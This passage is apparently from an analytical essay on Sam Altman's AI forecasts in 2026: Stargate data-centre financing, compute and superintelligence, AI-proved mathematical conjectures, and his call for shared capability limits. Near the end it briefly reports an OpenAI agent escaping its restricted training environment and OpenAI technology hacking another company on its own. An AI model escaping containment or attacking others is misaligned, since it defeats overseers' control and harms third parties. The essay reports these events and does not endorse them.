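Both companies aimed for 200 megawatts in 2026. In mid-November that capacity was still "supposed to be live this year", according to a press release in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026). Even if it arrives on time, it will be only 4% of the planned campus. The danger of missiles may delay the project far more than Musk's intervention, which was much discussed in 2025, did.

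### Who will pay for the rest

The later sites will cost more than Abilene. When Altman visited the Michigan site in June 2026, his interviewer, David Faber, put the price of one gigawatt at $45–50 billion. The land and buildings account for $16 billion, and Oracle had told Faber that at least another $30 billion would go into them. Altman said he was "very confident" that the investment would pay off (CNBC, 2026). He said the price of using AI was falling but demand was growing faster.

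Altman also said companies were telling him that they spent a great deal on AI and knew some of that spending worked, but could not tell which part. He called this the fairest current criticism of AI and bet that companies would sort it out within a year or two. If they do so by cutting spending that doesn't work, OpenAI may sell less computing than it expects just as the new sites open.

By then, OpenAI's promises had grown well beyond Stargate. Ma (2025) reports that an interviewer asked Altman how a company with a reported $13 billion in annual revenue could make commitments of $1.4 trillion. "We're doing well more revenue than that," Altman replied, but even twice that revenue would have fallen far short of the commitments. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) described an OpenAI plan to spend as much as $600 billion on compute by 2030. It also cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI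 had missed several monthly revenue targets and that the company's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had warned colleagues about paying for future computing contracts. Altman and Friar called the claims "ridiculous".

Nvidia, which sells the chips, signed a letter of intent in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI's infrastructure. Altman told reporters at Abilene that chips make up a huge part of the cost, while revenue arrives only over the months in which customers use them. Nvidia's help would let OpenAI "pay as we go". In August 2026 The Information's *Nvidia $100B OpenAI Credit Support, Tesla’s Radical ‘Flying’ Roaster* (2026) discussed $100 billion of backing from Nvidia for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio. Such support makes borrowing easier, but it concentrates the risk in Nvidia, which would lose a large customer and have to cover its debts if OpenAI could not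 pay.

By November investors were more reluctant. Tangermann (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* that OpenAI was falling short in its fundraising. The next day, Lee (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that Gulf funds were discussing a share in a $20–30 billion round. At the Michigan price, the whole round would pay for roughly half a gigawatt if OpenAI spent it on nothing else.

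If Musk meant that the partners could not pay for a first large site, he was wrong, because the Abilene site exists. Altman's confidence about the other 8 or 9 gigawatts depended on money that OpenAI had not yet earned or raised, and this was still true in late 2026.

### Whether more compute leads to superintelligence

Altman told CNBC that he wants so much compute because it makes OpenAI's services cheaper and its models smarter. Only smarter models could lead to superintelligence, but most of the evidence that OpenAI needs more compute is about making its services cheaper.

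In July 2026, for example, he admitted that OpenAI had "badly undershot" on compute, because he "got psyched out by the financial markets". *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute* (Podcast Alpha, 2026) quotes the remark, which probably comes from *Sam Altman* (Morse, 2026), a nearly 70-minute interview on the podcast *Relentless*, released the day before. Altman had an interest in persuading investors that OpenAI should spend more. But he also said that OpenAI had closed Sora, its video generator, to free compute for coding tools, although he believed that Sora "would have been super successful". Giving up a promising product for this reason shows that OpenAI was short of compute. The shortage shows that OpenAI could sell more AI with more compute, but not how much smarter the AI would become.

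Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, addressed that question in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of building and training models, had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number.

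At the peak speed Epoch estimates for Abilene, about 2 × 10^21 operations per second, the site could perform 10^26 operations in 14 hours. Real training runs well below peak speed and often uses slower, more precise arithmetic, so several days is more realistic. Even so, a company with Abilene to itself could train dozens of such models in a year. Kaplan was describing Anthropic's models, and OpenAI may train differently, since GPT-6 Astra was its largest run to date. But if a rival can reach the frontier with a few days of computing at one site, a lack of computers for the final training run probably isn't what separates today's models from superintelligence.

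OpenAI executive Friar (2026) argued in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that AI advances fastest when chips, software and models improve together. ThePrint reports that Altman told TIME in August that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be "specifically on pretraining in research". At the time, Abilene had about four times as much compute as in the previous autumn, so the extra machines had not prevented the lapse.

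Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because better methods come from experiments and experiments need computers. A new training method may work on a small model but fail on a large one, and researchers have to run it to find out. As AI systems take over some of this research, they also need computers to run on. Stargate could therefore speed up progress even if no single model ever needs a whole site. How much it would help depends on whether researchers are short of computers or of good ideas to test. Altman's remarks in July and August suggest that OpenAI had been short of both.

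## Scientific discovery as the test of superintelligence, and how Altman's outlook changed

Altman told Mayne he would call a system superintelligent if it could make new scientific discoveries on its own or greatly increase what human researchers could discover. According to The Decoder, he said that no system had done either by June 2025, but that he found the pace of progress "super impressive".

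This criterion is easier to apply than the usual definition of superintelligence, because discoveries leave a public record, but it is also much weaker. A system has to meet only one half of it, and even a narrow tool can greatly increase what researchers discover. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, did that for biologists well before 2025, and hardly anyone calls it superintelligent. Altman had earlier used the word for something much more powerful. In 2023 he, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, described systems with "power beyond any technology yet created", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

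Seven weeks after the podcast, Altman gave a stricter test in an interview with Cleo Abram. In Huge Conversations' *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What’s Next* (2025), he said a system would feel like superintelligence to him if it did better AI research than OpenAI's whole research team and ran the company better than he did.

In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay from the same month as the podcast, Altman wrote that AI agents able to do "real cognitive work" had arrived in 2025. Systems that could "figure out novel insights" would likely follow in 2026, and robots that could do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. He later bet, in the interview with Abram, that by late 2027 most people would agree that AI had made a significant discovery. The question came from Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, who asked him to leave aside mathematics and specialised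 systems such as AlphaFold. The exclusion of mathematics matters because AI's most impressive discoveries since then have been in that field.

### The local smoothing conjecture

On 18 October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, posed by the mathematician Christopher Sogge in 1991, which is about how waves focus. When waves from many directions arrive in step, they add up, and for an instant the combined wave can be far more extreme than anything in the starting wave. Sogge conjectured that the most extreme focusing is always brief, so focusing is much weaker at a typical moment than at the worst one.

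Mathematicians measure the effect in derivatives, which here means how much smoother the starting wave must be to keep the later wave under control. Suppose we measure a wave's size by averaging its p-th power, so that a higher p gives more weight to the peaks. In n dimensions, controlling the wave at the worst instant can require (n − 1)(1/2 − 1/p) derivatives. Sogge conjectured that also averaging over a stretch of time reduces this by almost 1/p of a derivative whenever p is at least 2n/(n − 1).

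The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture says that a set containing a line segment of length one in every direction must have the full dimension of the space around it, even if the set has zero volume. It is connected to waves because a wave can be treated as a sum of packets that each travel along a thin tube. If tubes pointing in different directions could fit into too small a space, the packets would overlap for too long, which local smoothing rules out. Stein's restriction conjecture limits how large a sum of waves can become when their frequencies lie on a curved surface such as a sphere.

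Human mathematicians had proved parts of this. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) credits Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang with proving local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl with proving the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. The model's proof covers all dimensions by introducing a new auxiliary equation, according to *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026). The model first wrote the argument in ordinary mathematical language. A day later OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI then consulted outside experts and, on their advice, published both versions on 26 October.

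This kind of checking matters when many proofs are released at once. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) counts 722 mathematics papers in OpenAI's October release, about 45% of them with Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.

Two days before the local smoothing proof, OpenAI's models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve. Hundreds of papers relied on that assumption. An AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November.

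Whether the models made these discoveries "on their own" depends on whether the phrase includes choosing the problem. People had posed all three problems and shown why they mattered, and *TASTE* and *IdeaTaste* suggest that experts are still better than models at judging which research is worth doing. But Altman did not require a system to invent its own questions, and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is no less an achievement because Fermat stated the theorem first.

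Mathematicians have a more practical complaint. OpenAI had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, but *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that mathematicians were learning little from the solution. OpenAI partly conceded the point in October. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says it asked experts to organise groups to make sense of them. A proof that nobody has understood still establishes that a statement is true, so it is reasonable to call it a discovery, but it may do little for the rest of mathematics until someone explains it.

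### Help for human researchers

A system would also meet Altman's criterion if it greatly increased what people can discover. There is less evidence of this, because a model's contribution to someone else's work is harder to see than a proof it wrote alone.

OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice* gives one example from theoretical physics. Nathaniel Craig, who leads the particle theory group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, worked with GPT-6 Astra on a way to define the Standard Model, the theory of the known elementary particles, on a grid of points. Astra helped turn the idea into a detailed proof. Craig was a visiting scientist at OpenAI, and one success doesn't show how common such successes are.

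Researchers' own estimates of their productivity are hard to use. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that scientists already reported that they were "two or three times more productive" than before AI. Taken literally, those reports might have met his criterion in the same month that he told Mayne nothing had. He presumably had a larger increase in mind, or did not think that getting more work done was the same as discovering more.

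### Where discovery is slower

A proposed drug has to be shown to work in patients, and AI can do little to speed up that testing. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to find rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs. On 9 September 2026 the company gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally precedes approval. According to Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, the trial is planned for 320 patients over 52 weeks.

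Altman had expected this kind of delay. He told Abram that much of science would need new instruments and experiments, not just harder thinking about existing data, because "the real world is slow and messy."

By December 2026 Altman expected the next big progress to come in biology and medicine. But he admitted, as Sanders reports, that experts disagree widely about how much AI can speed up biology while experiments are slow and data are scarce.

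Mathematics avoids this delay because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. A model can therefore discard thousands of failed attempts and keep one that has been verified, while a company testing a drug has to follow patients for a year to get a single answer.

### Whether the discoveries amount to superintelligence

By October 2026, AI had met Altman's June 2025 criterion in mathematics, theoretical computer science and mathematical physics. In mathematical physics, OpenAI's models proved in September that quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, exists as a rigorous mathematical theory, and 张 reports that a formal check was complete on 16 October. Rentosertib could become an example from medicine if the trial succeeds. The forecast of "novel insights" in 2026 was right. The bet about late 2027 is still open on Collison's terms, which excluded mathematics,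 and its outcome also depends on what most people will agree to call significant.

None of this makes the models superintelligent in the usual sense. A system that far exceeded people in most intellectual work would also have better research ideas, but in *IdeaTaste* experts rated the models' proposals below human papers. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030, yet he has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. A model without those abilities would struggle to pass the stricter test Altman gave Abram, which requires it to outdo OpenAI's whole research team.

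Altman no longer seems to use his June 2025 criterion either. In December 2026 he said that even current models were "obviously capable of net new discovery", which would make them superintelligent if discovery were enough. But a week earlier, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Brockman had written "we look ahead to superintelligence", treating it as something still to come.

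### The pretraining record

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI tracks its models' progress using perplexity, its "closest approximation of model IQ". The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published its scores in November 2026. Perplexity is calculated from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

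Models with lower loss are usually more capable, but nobody knows how low the loss would have to be for a model to choose experiments as well as the best researchers do.

### From the gentle singularity to shared limits

In June 2025 Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the "takeoff" toward superintelligence had started, and that living through it would probably feel "impressive but manageable". He called the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to build better AI, which then does the same. He acknowledged serious risks. He proposed first solving the alignment problem, so that AI reliably acts on what people really want, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He proposed no limit on how capable it should become.

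He also noticed that AI's effects on the economy could lag behind its test scores. In August 2025 he told Abram that people who had seen GPT-4's results in advance might have predicted effects on jobs that had not yet occurred, and he suspected the same would happen with GPT-5.

Altman was still cheerful in July 2026, when he said the singularity had arrived and called it "awesome for the world". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) notes that he spoke days after OpenAI's technology had hacked another company on its own. His tone changed in the autumn. In October, on Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, he said his field had not done "a great job of explaining" why AI's possible harms were worth it. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that on 18 November he told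 The New York Times that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", and that it could happen by accident as well as by design.

In the post of 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of the future by building it. They asked AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. Constantin reports that they suggested using perplexity as the common measure and basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do.

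They did not say where that threshold should be, who would check that companies observed it, or what would happen to a company that did not. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since an obligation to prove safety first would constrain companies if someone enforced it. But perplexity compares one model with another, whereas Altman wants to limit models relative to people, so he would need some way to convert one comparison into the other.

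On 6 December he explained his reasons on the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's podcast. He agreed with "the SF crowd", San Francisco's technology industry, that "we are on the eve of the singularity." Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, adds that Altman called himself a natural accelerationist and reached his conclusion about limits with regret. Sanders quotes him as having "not super-high" confidence that companies could start full recursive self-improvement and "nothing goes wrong for people." He did not think the limits had to be permanent, "because I think people will get smarter." This need not contradict his remark about his children, since people can get smarter without catching up with AI.

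These statements don't clearly show that Altman changed his timetable. He said in June 2025 that the takeoff was under way, in July 2026 that the singularity was here, and in December 2026 that it was still to come. "Singularity" has no agreed threshold, and he seems to use the word for whatever stage AI has reached. His priorities did change. In 2025, he wanted alignment first and then the widest possible access. In December 2026, he said that limits on the speed and extent of self-improvement seemed more important to him than letting everyone use new models before OpenAI used them for automated research. He had already joined Brockman and Sutskever in calling for oversight of superintelligence in 2023, so his optimism in June 2025 looks like a temporary departure from an older concern.

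### Altman's interest in his forecasts

Altman's company sells AI and needs enormous sums from investors, so he benefits when people believe superintelligence is near. Warnings can help him too, because they imply that the product is powerful, and shared limits would also slow his rivals. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, responded sarcastically to the November post: "If only there was someone who could do something about it."

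In September an AI agent escaped from the restricted environment where OpenAI was training it, and the company says it stopped work on its strongest models for a time. Constantin quotes OpenAI's statement that this came "at a real competitive cost". On the day of Altman's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that his company was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Both pauses set the companies back enough to suggest that the worry is more than marketing, though they don't show that Altman's forecasts are right.

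Altman stands to gain from his forecasts, which is a reason to check the dated ones against events. His forecast of novel insights in 2026 was correct, so it would have been a mistake to dismiss it because of his stake in it.

Nobody can find out whether full recursive self-improvement would go safely except by trying it, and Altman himself has little confidence on the question.
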